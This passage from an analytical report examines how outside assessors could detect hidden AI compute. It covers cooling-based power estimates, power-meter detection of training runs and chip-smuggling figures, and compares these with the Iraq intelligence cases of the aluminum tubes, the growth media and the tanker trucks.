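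Finally, the analyst divides equipment power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. This requires knowing the type of chip, which owners often do not disclose. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips the owner had bought about three months before the building opened.

### How far off the estimate can be

Epoch AI says that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's figure. It has seen smaller errors in practice. The model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips. Epoch AI also calculates that 80 percent of its estimates of equipment power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

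The method would probably perform worse against a hidden site than these results suggest. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the reference figures, so those figures are not an independent test. The comparisons also come from sites where someone had disclosed useful information. A government hiding a project would try to prevent such disclosures, so an assessor should allow for the factor of two.

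An accurate estimate of cooling capacity can also mislead an analyst about the amount of computing at a site. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But Epoch AI's page *Google Omaha* puts each building's equipment power at only 79 megawatts, which suggests the cooling towers have much spare capacity. An analyst who had only the satellite image would probably have overestimated the computing there.

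Using more sources narrows the range of estimates. For the data center at Abilene, Epoch AI drew six estimates of facility power from company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300.

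Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips and each needs a kilowatt of equipment power. The site then needs 100 megawatts of equipment power and 130 megawatts of facility power. If an analyst estimates 130 megawatts from the cooling but could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 to 260 megawatts, enough for roughly 50,000 to 200,000 H100s. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of only 1.4, the range would be about 71,000 to 140,000 chips.

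The figure of one kilowatt per chip is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, allows about 10 megawatts of facility power for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or one kilowatt each. The published figures for Colossus, 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, come to 1.5 kilowatts each, though some of those chips may not be H100s. The same 130 megawatts would supply 130,000 chips at one kilowatt each, but about 87,000 at 1.5 kilowatts.

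How much uncertainty about the number of chips matters depends on the question. Running at a third of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 88 days to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. With 50,000 chips it would take about 175 days, and with 200,000 about 44. In all three cases, the assessor could conclude that the site can do that much training within half a year. The assessor would need a much better estimate to conclude that the site is larger than a rival's.

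### Newer chips in the same building

Chip designers keep getting more computation out of each watt, so a given amount of power supports more compute every year. Epoch AI assigns the same equipment power to each of the five buildings that Google has built or is expected to build at Omaha, but the fifth would have ten times the compute of the first.

The table compares three of these buildings with two of the largest American sites and a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips. The figures for the Inner Mongolia site are estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last column shows compute divided by equipment power.

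| Site | Equipment power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, first building (2024) | 79 | 40,000 | 51,000 |
| Google Omaha, third building (2026) | 79 | 111,000 | 141,000 |
| Google Omaha, fifth building (projected for 2028) | 79 | 401,000 | 508,000 |
| Huawei Horinger (August 2026) | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana (late 2026) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 79,000 |
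| Colossus 2, Tennessee (late 2026) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 118,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but about a quarter less compute. Huawei's Horinger site has 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7 percent of its compute. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate its compute at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. Analysts could also underestimate a site's compute if its owner installed better chips than outsiders think it has. An error about the type of chip can therefore be larger than the error in the cooling model, and satellite images of a finished building are little help in correcting it.

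### Whether the equipment is running

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, but average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) gathered data on 403 very large American data centers and assumed loads between 48 and 70 percent of capacity. A site with 130 megawatts of facility power might therefore average between 62 and 104 megawatts in normal use.

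Ordinary satellite images give some clues about activity. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged that a building was operating because some of its cooling fans appeared as colored smears. A satellite may record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving fan appears in more than one position. Epoch AI also looked for water vapor above the towers and cars parked outside. Another building had a crane over it and no visible vapor, which suggested that it was not yet in full operation. These clues are fairly good evidence that a building has opened, but they reveal little about how heavily its chips are used.

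Thermal images measure heat instead of reflected light. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that its images, with pixels about 3.5 meters across, show which cooling units and substations are active and when a new site starts up. SatVu sells these images, and its article includes no test of how often such readings are right. FAS thinks useful signs would probably be visible at this resolution, but treats the subject as future research. Because each image records only one moment, an analyst would need many images taken in similar weather to tell a site that runs day and night from one that happened to be busy.

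Electricity records are more direct, because they measure how much power the site takes from the grid. In May 2025, Memphis's utility announced that it was supplying 150 megawatts to Colossus and expected to add another 150 that fall. The announcement confirmed what FAS had inferred from the size of a new substation, that the substation would provide about 150 megawatts.

Grid records can miss power that a site generates for itself. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had permission for only 15, according to FAS. A foreign assessor may not get grid records at all. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that monitoring power requires the utility's cooperation, which a rival government has no reason to allow.

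### Cryptocurrency mines and other large users of power

A cryptocurrency mine is a building full of computers that earn coins by performing the calculations behind a digital currency such as bitcoin. A large mine draws as much power as a large AI data center and must also get rid of the heat. Cryptocurrency mines are therefore one of the most likely sources of false alarms when searching for hidden AI sites by their power use.

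SatVu's main example of thermal imaging is a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the company's image showed heat from the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards, and that SatVu used it to tell active parts of the site from dormant ones. The heat does not show that the computers were mining bitcoin, and AI chips in the same buildings could have produced a similar pattern.

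Ordinary images may distinguish AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines better than heat or power readings do. Guidi and colleagues left mines out of their study, noting that they have different hardware and cooling. An analyst who knows what mining companies usually build can look for those differences, but not all owners follow the usual designs. An owner can also convert a mine to AI and keep its valuable grid connection, so analysts should recheck even the sites they have correctly labeled as mines.

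An assessor would also have to rule out sites other than mines. *How to Catch a GPU* lists smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, and large hospital and university campuses among the customers with continuous loads. It also cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese facilities. An assessor could rule out most of the smelters and hospitals by their visible features, but not from a power reading alone.

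### AI and other computing

Cooling can also help distinguish AI from other kinds of computing. At Horinger, construction started on three zones at the same time. Epoch AI counted only the west and south zones as AI sites because they later received the amount of cooling that AI needs and the north zone did not.

AI chips concentrate a lot of power in a small space, so a building's power per square meter can help indicate whether it contains them. Guidi and colleagues found an average of about 1,600 watts of facility power per square meter of floor across their 403 data centers, and they note that newer AI sites can be much denser than older cloud sites. A building with several times the average probably contains AI chips or similarly demanding hardware, such as a supercomputer for weather forecasting or engineering. A low figure doesn't rule out AI, since an owner can spread the chips over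 more floor space.

### Training and inference

Rapid changes in a site's power draw might show whether its AI chips are training a model or running a finished one, which outside images cannot show. When a developer trains a model on many chips, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step. Power rises while they compute and drops by about 30 percent while they communicate, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Running a finished model does not produce this shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

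*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in the power draw of a whole facility. The method divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, works out which frequencies stand out in each, and searches for one that stays strong from frame to frame. It allows that frequency to drift slowly, because a faulty chip or hot weather can change the pace of training. In simulations with moderate drift, the method caught all of the training runs, while a test for a single fixed frequency caught 23 percent.

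At every amount of drift Kimpson and colleagues tested, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so a site doing only inference would set off about three false alarms a day. They therefore combined the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. With this change, only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run produced a false alarm.

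The results all come from simulated data. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real data center. The method also identifies training only by its regular cycle, and servers that process long prompts under steady load, or a company that evaluates its models in large batches, could produce a similar one.

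The access this method requires is a larger obstacle for a suspicious government. Someone the assessor trusts has to install a meter on the facility's power supply and protect it from tampering. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each covering no more than half a second. When Kimpson and colleagues slowed their simulated meter to one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Utility records that give only hourly or quarter-hourly averages would not show the rhythm at all.

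Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real measurements but had to take them closer to the hardware. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's internal numbers. The results from one chip on a test bench may not hold for a data center with 100,000, and an assessor would need access to the servers to attach the probes.

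A chip's built-in sensors are another source of evidence. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings taken once a second and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, though it was much less successful on the hardest disguised cases. But the owner's software reports these readings and could falsify them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes classifying work from data collected on chips, servers or network switches, which again requires access inside the site.

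Owners who know about the monitoring can disguise their training. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found nearly doubled the computation needed in a small-scale test, yet it escaped a full day's monitoring in only 13 percent of simulated runs. Power readings are worse at measuring how much hidden work a site has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that even a perfect meter sets only a weak limit on this amount, because the energy used per operation varies widely.

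Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that it would be difficult to classify a hostile state's computing from its power use. The 2026 studies give some reason for more optimism, but only where the state has agreed to let monitors install equipment. They are of almost no use to an intelligence agency that has only satellites and patchy grid data.

### Ordinary training and a hidden AGI effort

Even if the assessor installed a good meter and found that a site had been training a large model for three months, they might not know the model's purpose. The rhythm in the power draw comes from how the chips share the work, and developers could use the same chips and training method for a commercial chatbot, a military system or a step toward AGI. No study described here reports a way to distinguish large training runs by purpose.

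Small size can help to clear a site. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 H100s would need nearly five years to repeat the training of Grok 4, and more than two years even if the site were twice as large as it looked. An assessor could reasonably rule out frontier training at such a site alone, though it might contribute to a run spread over several sites. A large site can't be ruled out this way, but its size isn't evidence of a secret project when companies openly build others just as big.

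Outsiders have a better chance of measuring a data center's capacity and activity than a chemical plant's, because the electricity a data center uses has to come out as heat. A chlorine plant's product leaves through pipes or in containers, and its buildings look much the same at half output as at full output. In Iraq, the agencies could see the plants at Fallujah II but not the worn equipment inside that kept production down.

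A sample can establish what a chemical plant has made, but an outsider can't collect anything from a data center that identifies the AI model inside as conclusively. An assessor may therefore know a site's size quite precisely but have no good evidence of its purpose, and should report confidence in each separately.

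## Reading purchases: aluminum tubes, bacterial growth media and AI chips

Measurements from outside reveal little about a site's purpose, so assessors also look at what its owner buys. A purchase is evidence of a secret program only if it fits that program better than it fits the owner's ordinary business. If a weapons laboratory and a brewery would both buy the same fermenter, the purchase does not help an assessor tell them apart.

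A purchase can fit the suspected use better than the ordinary use because the item has features that the ordinary use doesn't require, or because the buyer ordered more than the ordinary use could consume. UNSCOM made both comparisons in 1995 and exposed Iraq's real biological weapons program. Seven years later, the American agencies neglected them when they judged Iraq's aluminum tubes.

### The aluminum tubes

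In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The Department of Energy thought Iraq wanted them as casings for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. Most agencies sided with the CIA in the 2002 Estimate and called the purchase "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

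According to *Case Study*, the tubes had the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq was using in its Nasser 81 rockets in 1996. They were also made of the same alloy, which Iraq had declared to international inspectors that year. Rocket makers in Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries have used this alloy too.

The agencies could have found this out. The CIA was more confident because the National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, thought the tubes' walls were too thick for a rocket. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the idea in September 2002 because it had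 already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges with rotors of that width could enrich uranium, but the prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War would have done four to five times as much enrichment work per machine. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough material for one weapon a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, and the Department of Energy pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever operated that many. An order that large is easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets, because each rocket can be fired only once.

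The CIA's analysts argued that the tubes were for centrifuges because Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design. The only centrifuges Iraq had built without much foreign help had aluminum rotors, some with walls even thicker than the tubes'. The Department of Energy replied that one of the old designs the CIA cited had never worked beyond a pilot plant. The CIA also thought Iraq was paying a high price, up to $17.50 a tube. An American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube, even without Iraq's strict limits on variation between tubes.

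Those strict limits were the most puzzling feature of the order because they seemed excessive for a rocket. But they were looser than the limits Iraq had set for its earlier centrifuges, and workers would have had to reshape the tubes to use them as rotors, which would have wasted the precision. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group heard that engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate, partly because their superiors wanted quick results. That doesn't fully explain the limits, because Iraq accepted lower-quality tubes from its own factories shortly before the war. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of senior officials.

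The best postwar evidence was how Iraq used aluminum shafts it already had. It had imported 500 tons of them, 120 millimeters across, before 1990. Wider tubes make better centrifuges, but in the months before the war Iraq was using the shafts in its rocket program.

The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear program but still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding one, partly because Iraq was also trying to buy magnets and high-speed balancing machines, which a centrifuge plant needs. These were also dual-use items, and the sources who reported on the magnets indicated that they were probably for missiles. The department's experts had compared the tubes with both possible uses in detail, but they accepted other purchases as evidence on much weaker grounds.

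### Purchases that Iraq only attempted

The agencies also wrote about attempted purchases as though Iraq had completed them. They stated in the 2002 Estimate that Iraq had covertly "procured" enough chemicals and equipment to produce limited amounts of chemical weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes at least seven intelligence reports behind this claim. Only one indicated that Iraq had obtained a chemical, and the others showed only that it had tried to obtain one. All the chemicals had legitimate civilian uses. Analysts from several agencies later told the committee that "sought" would have been more accurate.

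An attempted purchase is some evidence of what a buyer wants, but it doesn't increase what the buyer can do. Iraq could not make sarin with chemicals that a supplier had refused to sell it. When the agencies wrote "procured" for attempted purchases, they presented evidence of interest as evidence of capability, and policymakers had no way to tell.

The evidence on biological equipment had the same weakness. The agencies gave the committee 19 reports of Iraqi attempts to buy dual-use biological equipment abroad. Only one showed a buyer connected to biological weapons, and only one indicated that Iraq had received the equipment. The CIA told the committee that most of the equipment was probably for legitimate research. The committee asked a senior official at the CIA's center for weapons intelligence whether any of the dual-use purchases had no possible legitimate explanation. The official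 replied that "the answer to that probably is no."

Despite that admission, the purchases could still have been for weapons. A weapons program needs ordinary equipment, and a careful one would buy only items with a good civilian explanation. But the agencies needed a reason to think that a weapons program was the more likely buyer, and the items themselves did not provide one.

Twenty purchases are no better as evidence than one if a country's hospitals, universities and factories would buy all the items anyway, even though the longer list can seem more convincing. The list becomes stronger evidence only if few civilian businesses would need that particular combination, as with the three compounds linked to VX that Iraq wanted to make for itself. A State Department analyst warned the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that lay readers would miss this distinction and assume that a purchase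 listed in an estimate about weapons of mass destruction was for weapons, even if the text mentioned civilian uses.

### Growth media and Al Hakam

UNSCOM had a much better case in 1995, when Iraq claimed that its biological work had been a ten-person military research program. The evidence against this was Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrient mixtures in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a weapons plant needs large amounts to produce bacteria in bulk. The Middle East Policy Council describes the discovery of these imports in late 1994 as the inspectors' first breakthrough.

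UNSCOM set out its evidence in an April 1995 report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995). A state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

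This comparison could hold even if the estimate of hospital use were far off. To finish the shipment within five years, hospitals would have had to use 7,800 kilograms a year, at least 39 times what Iraq reported. The agencies' 2002 claim about chlorine had far less margin for error.

The media were also unsuited to hospital use. They spoil quickly once opened, so hospital suppliers normally sell them in packages of a kilogram or less, but Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It had ordered only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin but did not include the types hospitals use most.

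Iraq said the order was a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM found that Iraq had bought more media in 1989 and 1990, some of it in large packages. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept ordering small quantities through its own import office. It once ordered a few kilograms of two media only months after the state agency had bought more than two tons of the same products.

UNSCOM then tried to account for the whole shipment. Inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. Iraq had not resupplied those hospitals, although it had plenty of the same media in good condition. Iraqi officials also admitted that documents they had presented as proof of delivery were recreations.

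Other purchases and a suspicious site supported the case. Iraq said its large plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, but the original design included expensive filters for the air entering and leaving an animal house. Such filters are useful for experiments with infectious agents, not for animals kept only to be fed. When Iraq bought one fermenter for Al Hakam, it gave the supplier a false certificate that named a different site.

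Iraq had also bought a spray dryer, supposedly to make a biological pesticide. The machine could produce particles between 1 and 10 micrometers across, a size that spreads a biological weapon efficiently but does not suit a pesticide, so the dryer did not fit Iraq's explanation. In 2002 the agencies cited Iraq's attempt to buy a mill that ground material to the same size, without mentioning that medical inhalers also need such particles. The mill would have been suspicious only if the agencies had ruled out pharmaceutical use.

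Iraq's secrecy about the growth media was also more informative than its later secrecy about civilian repairs. Iraq bought the media two years before the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1990, so it did not have to disguise the purchase to get around them.

FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a digest of United Nations reports, says that UNSCOM confronted Iraq in February 1995 and that Iraq denied everything. On July 1 Iraq admitted running an offensive program and producing two agents in quantity at Al Hakam. It still denied putting them into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, the head of its military industries, left the country.

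UNSCOM had advantages that an outside assessor would usually lack. Its inspectors could enter the storage sites and question Iraqi officials, and Iraq had to declare its hospitals' consumption. Even so, UNSCOM told the Security Council in April only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used the materials to produce biological agents. In 2002, the American agencies expressed more certainty about purchases with far less evidence.

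### Applying the comparisons to AI chips

The kind of chip is weak evidence, since a secret AGI effort would want the same hardware as a chatbot company. Networking equipment may be slightly more informative, because chips need very fast connections to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart suggest, however, that small groups of chips could run text models efficiently with much slower connections outside the group. Someone who orders thousands of chips and the equipment to join them into one cluster probably intends to train a model, but commercial developers train models too.

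The quantity of chips bought is also harder to judge than the quantity of growth media was, because demand for compute has no obvious limit. An assessor can more usefully compare the chips with the space and power available to run them. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, describes a Bangkok company, OBON, that bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers. American officials say OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data center space needed to house them. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers running.

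The mismatch suggested that some of the servers were going elsewhere. American prosecutors have since alleged that smugglers diverted $510 million worth of them to China. Nvidia argues that the order should not have been a warning, because a startup may buy servers first and use them to raise money for a data center. That is a reasonable objection to treating the mismatch as proof, but not to asking where the servers were. The mismatch could indicate only that the buyer was not the final user, not who that user was or what they wanted the chips for.

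### From the factory to the data center

Chips are easiest to count when they are new. Nvidia has most of its chips made and packaged by one company, TSMC, in Taiwan. The chips may then go through several rounds of testing, sometimes in another country, before companies such as Super Micro build them into servers. After that, they pass through many companies, including resellers, cloud providers and firms whose real owners are hard to identify.

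Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips partly because the early part of this supply chain is so narrow, and partly because training can be decentralized. A search for one huge building would not find a project spread over many sites, but a count of the chips might still reveal that many were missing.

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* summarizes an investigation by C4ADS, an American nonprofit, into how chips reach China despite US export controls. Some Chinese universities and research institutes buy them as small parts of larger contracts with several vendors. Other chips travel through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a shipment there from Taiwan has an ordinary explanation even if the chips later go on to Hong Kong. Shell companies are the largest category.

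In the OBON case, the accused allegedly deceived server inspectors by using a hair dryer to remove labels from real servers and sticking them onto dummies. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* adds that the companies often leave inspections to local salespeople, who benefit from further sales. An assessor who relies on sales records may therefore count chips in Thailand that are in China.

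### Estimates of smuggled chips

Published estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China vary widely. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) gives figures from two American research groups, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for Progress. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a blog post, cites a range from Epoch AI. The consultancy SemiAnalysis measures the chips by their power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

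| Estimate by | Period | Amount smuggled into China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips (an assumption) |
| SemiAnalysis | Recent years, as of late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips |

These figures cover different periods and use different units, so an assessor should not add them up. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is especially hard to convert into a number of chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that it would be about 2.1 million chips if all were H200s rated at 700 watts, or 1.5 million if all were newer B200s rated at 1,000 watts. SemiAnalysis did not explain how it measured power. If it counted all the electricity a data center needs, at 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure would mean 1 to 1.5 million chips.

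Epoch AI's range is wide, from nearly three times the compute that xAI used to train Grok 4 to well above the capacity of Colossus 2. Either amount could support frontier training if one developer had all of it. But the chips went to many buyers, so the national total does not show what any single project could do.

Estimates of China's total stock are uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it. If the share were exactly a third, Epoch's range for the number of smuggled chips would imply a national total between about 0.9 million and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The real spread is probably narrower, because a larger number of smuggled chips would make up a larger share of the total.

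Analysts rely partly on knowing where manufacturers' output went. SemiAnalysis tracks both production and destinations in its model. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of the chips American companies planned to produce in 2026, and its figures imply total production of about 6.9 million. An analyst who assigned 4 percent of those chips to the wrong country could miss all the smuggling or report the same amount where there was none.

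Criminal cases provide firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. With $510 million from the Super Micro case, $300 million from a case described by Engadget and $40 million from a case in Taiwan, the total is about $1 billion. C4ADS found 56 chips that had sold for $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. At that price, the four cases would cover about 33,000 chips, around a ninth of Epoch AI's low estimate.

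That calculation tends to overstate the number of smuggled chips in the court cases, since the dollar figures include other server parts and some attempted exports, and courts have not yet tested all the charges. The larger estimates could still be right, because police catch only some smugglers. But the gap means that most of the chips in those estimates are inferred from models and assumptions rather than from traced shipments.

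### DeepSeek and the data centers in western China

In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had developed a new model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. According to the report, smugglers had taken apart equipment in other countries and brought the chips into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such claims "far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

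Almost a year later, *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, AFP reporting reproduced by Head Topics, still relied on The Information's report for the claim. The smuggling is plausible, since other cases have shown that people can move whole servers into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of it, but the company had a commercial interest in denying it, so its statement is weak evidence that nothing happened. An assessor should treat the claim as unconfirmed and not take the quality of DeepSeek's models as confirmation, because Chinese companies can also legally rent Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. The export rules restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it.

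The other case concerns data centers in western China, including the Xinjiang region. Bloomberg reported that operators were building dozens of them, with room for 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans showed only that the operators wanted the chips. Counting the 115,000 as existing stock would have repeated the agencies' error of writing "procured" when Iraq had only tried to buy.

American officials now believe that smugglers have brought at least that many chips into China, according to Engadget's account of Bloomberg's later reporting. This makes the plans more credible, because it suggests that operators could have found enough chips. To check whether the chips are in those buildings, an assessor would need evidence from the sites, such as cooling equipment that matches the plans.

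Even if every building were full, the chips might not form a single project. Spread evenly over 30 sites, 115,000 chips would be fewer than 4,000 per site. A site with that many H100s would need years to repeat a frontier training run on its own. To train faster, the owners would have to connect many of the sites, and a list of planned purchases does not show whether they intend to.

### Counting chips against known sites

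An assessor could try to account for a country's chips as UNSCOM accounted for the growth media:

unlocated chips = chips acquired − chips at known sites − chips retired or in storage

Estimating a country's unlocated chips requires subtracting one large estimate from another, so modest errors in either can exceed the difference. Suppose a country made or legally imported chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents, and smugglers added between 290,000 and 1.6 million, Epoch AI's range for China, for a total of between 2.29 and 3.6 million. If its known sites hold about 2 million, give or take 20 percent, they hold between 1.6 and 2.4 million. Ignoring retired and stored chips, the unlocated stock could be anywhere from zero to 2 million H100-equivalents.

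Many unlocated chips would also have innocent explanations. Most of the compute missing from Epoch AI's public database is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has cataloged. Other chips may be waiting for a site or for permission. 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, a Bulgarian newspaper article based on New York Post and Reuters reports, says that Chinese authorities held up deliveries of 600,000 H200s in November 2026 and that the chips piled up in Hong Kong warehouses. An assessor who subtracted only the chips in data centers from the total might have mistaken the warehoused chips for the stock of a huge hidden project.

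Power use offers a partial check. A million H100s in use would need roughly 1.3 gigawatts of facility power, which is hard to hide at one site but easier to hide across hundreds. If an assessor estimates that a million chips are unaccounted for and satellite searches find no large unexplained site, the chips may be in storage or widely scattered, or the estimate may be wrong.

The count also misses chips that a country's companies rent abroad, which would appear in the other country's total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets a more demanding standard for a future agreement, under which states would have to rule out both hidden data centers and large, scattered collections of chips. UNSCOM came close to that standard for growth media because it had reliable import figures and could enter the storage sites. Without verified declarations, an assessor of AI chips has neither reliable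 import figures nor access to the places where chips are kept.

For now, the count is more useful for setting an upper limit than for finding a hidden project. If even generous assumptions leave only 20,000 chips unlocated, a large secret training run is unlikely unless the owner is using a known site. A much larger number of unlocated chips would justify a closer search, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had assembled them in one place.

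### Why smuggling does not show an AGI effort

Smugglers have an obvious profit motive that has nothing to do with AGI. According to 24 Chasa, sellers in China were asking up to $3 million for Nvidia's B300 servers, which cost about $550,000 in the United States. A dealer can profit without knowing what the buyer will do with the server.

The buyers also have ordinary reasons to break the rules. Expansión cites CNAS researchers who say Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips because they perform better, are easier to get in quantity and have more mature software. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. If nearly every serious Chinese developer wants Nvidia chips, an assessor learns little when one of them gets some illegally.

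The rules for the same chip can also change. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. On the same day, the Justice Department revealed a case against a network that had smuggled Nvidia chips there. A Chinese company might have needed a smuggler to get an H200 in the spring of 2025, but been able to apply to buy one legally a year later for the same work.

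Hiding a chip purchase from the Chinese public might be more informative than hiding it from American officials. Chinese law does not stop local vendors from selling restricted American chips, and GZERO Media reports that research institutes' purchases of them appear in public records. A buyer who avoided those records would need another reason for secrecy. But China has banned imports of several Nvidia models since May 2026, so some buyers now have a motive to hide ordinary purchases from their own government.

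A stronger sign would be a single buyer gathering hundreds of thousands of modern chips and the equipment to connect them, with no known customers or products that needed them. However, a company preparing a commercial model in secret might do the same. A government could also supply a hidden project without smuggling, using Chinese-made chips or legally imported H200s, so an assessor who watched only the black market could miss it.

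## Reading trucks and other signs of change

Iraq's chlorine plants and attempted purchases gave the American agencies reasons to suspect a chemical weapons program, but they did not show that Iraq had started making weapons again. The agencies based that judgment mainly on a type of tanker truck. Such trucks had accompanied Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1980s, and in the spring of 2002 analysts began to notice them in satellite images of ammunition depots.

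The analysts concluded that the depots held chemical weapons and that Iraq was moving more of these weapons than before. They were wrong about what the trucks were for, and they may have seen more activity only because the United States was taking more photographs.

### Al Musayyib and the other depots

The agencies' view of Iraq's chemical weapons had changed little for years. They thought Iraq had kept some old agent and could restart production within weeks, but through 2001 they reported no evidence of large-scale production. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Iraq dispersed military units, apparently because it expected American strikes. According to *Case Study*, the CIA found no evidence that the munitions Iraq moved then were chemical.

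From March 2002, satellite images showed trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots. At about 11 sites, analysts saw signs they associated with chemical weapons. The most important was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took it for a decontamination vehicle, used to clean up after a leak.

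One of the strongest cases was the Al Musayyib Barracks, a base of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. A tanker stood at a small guarded storage area there while cargo trucks came and went. After the traffic stopped, someone leveled the ground, and the tanker left. Analysts suspected that Iraq had leveled the ground to hide traces of chemical weapons, although they noted in one report that depots commonly level ground to prevent fires.

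The agencies reasoned from the trucks to renewed production in four steps:

1. The images showed Samarra-type trucks at suspected weapons sites.
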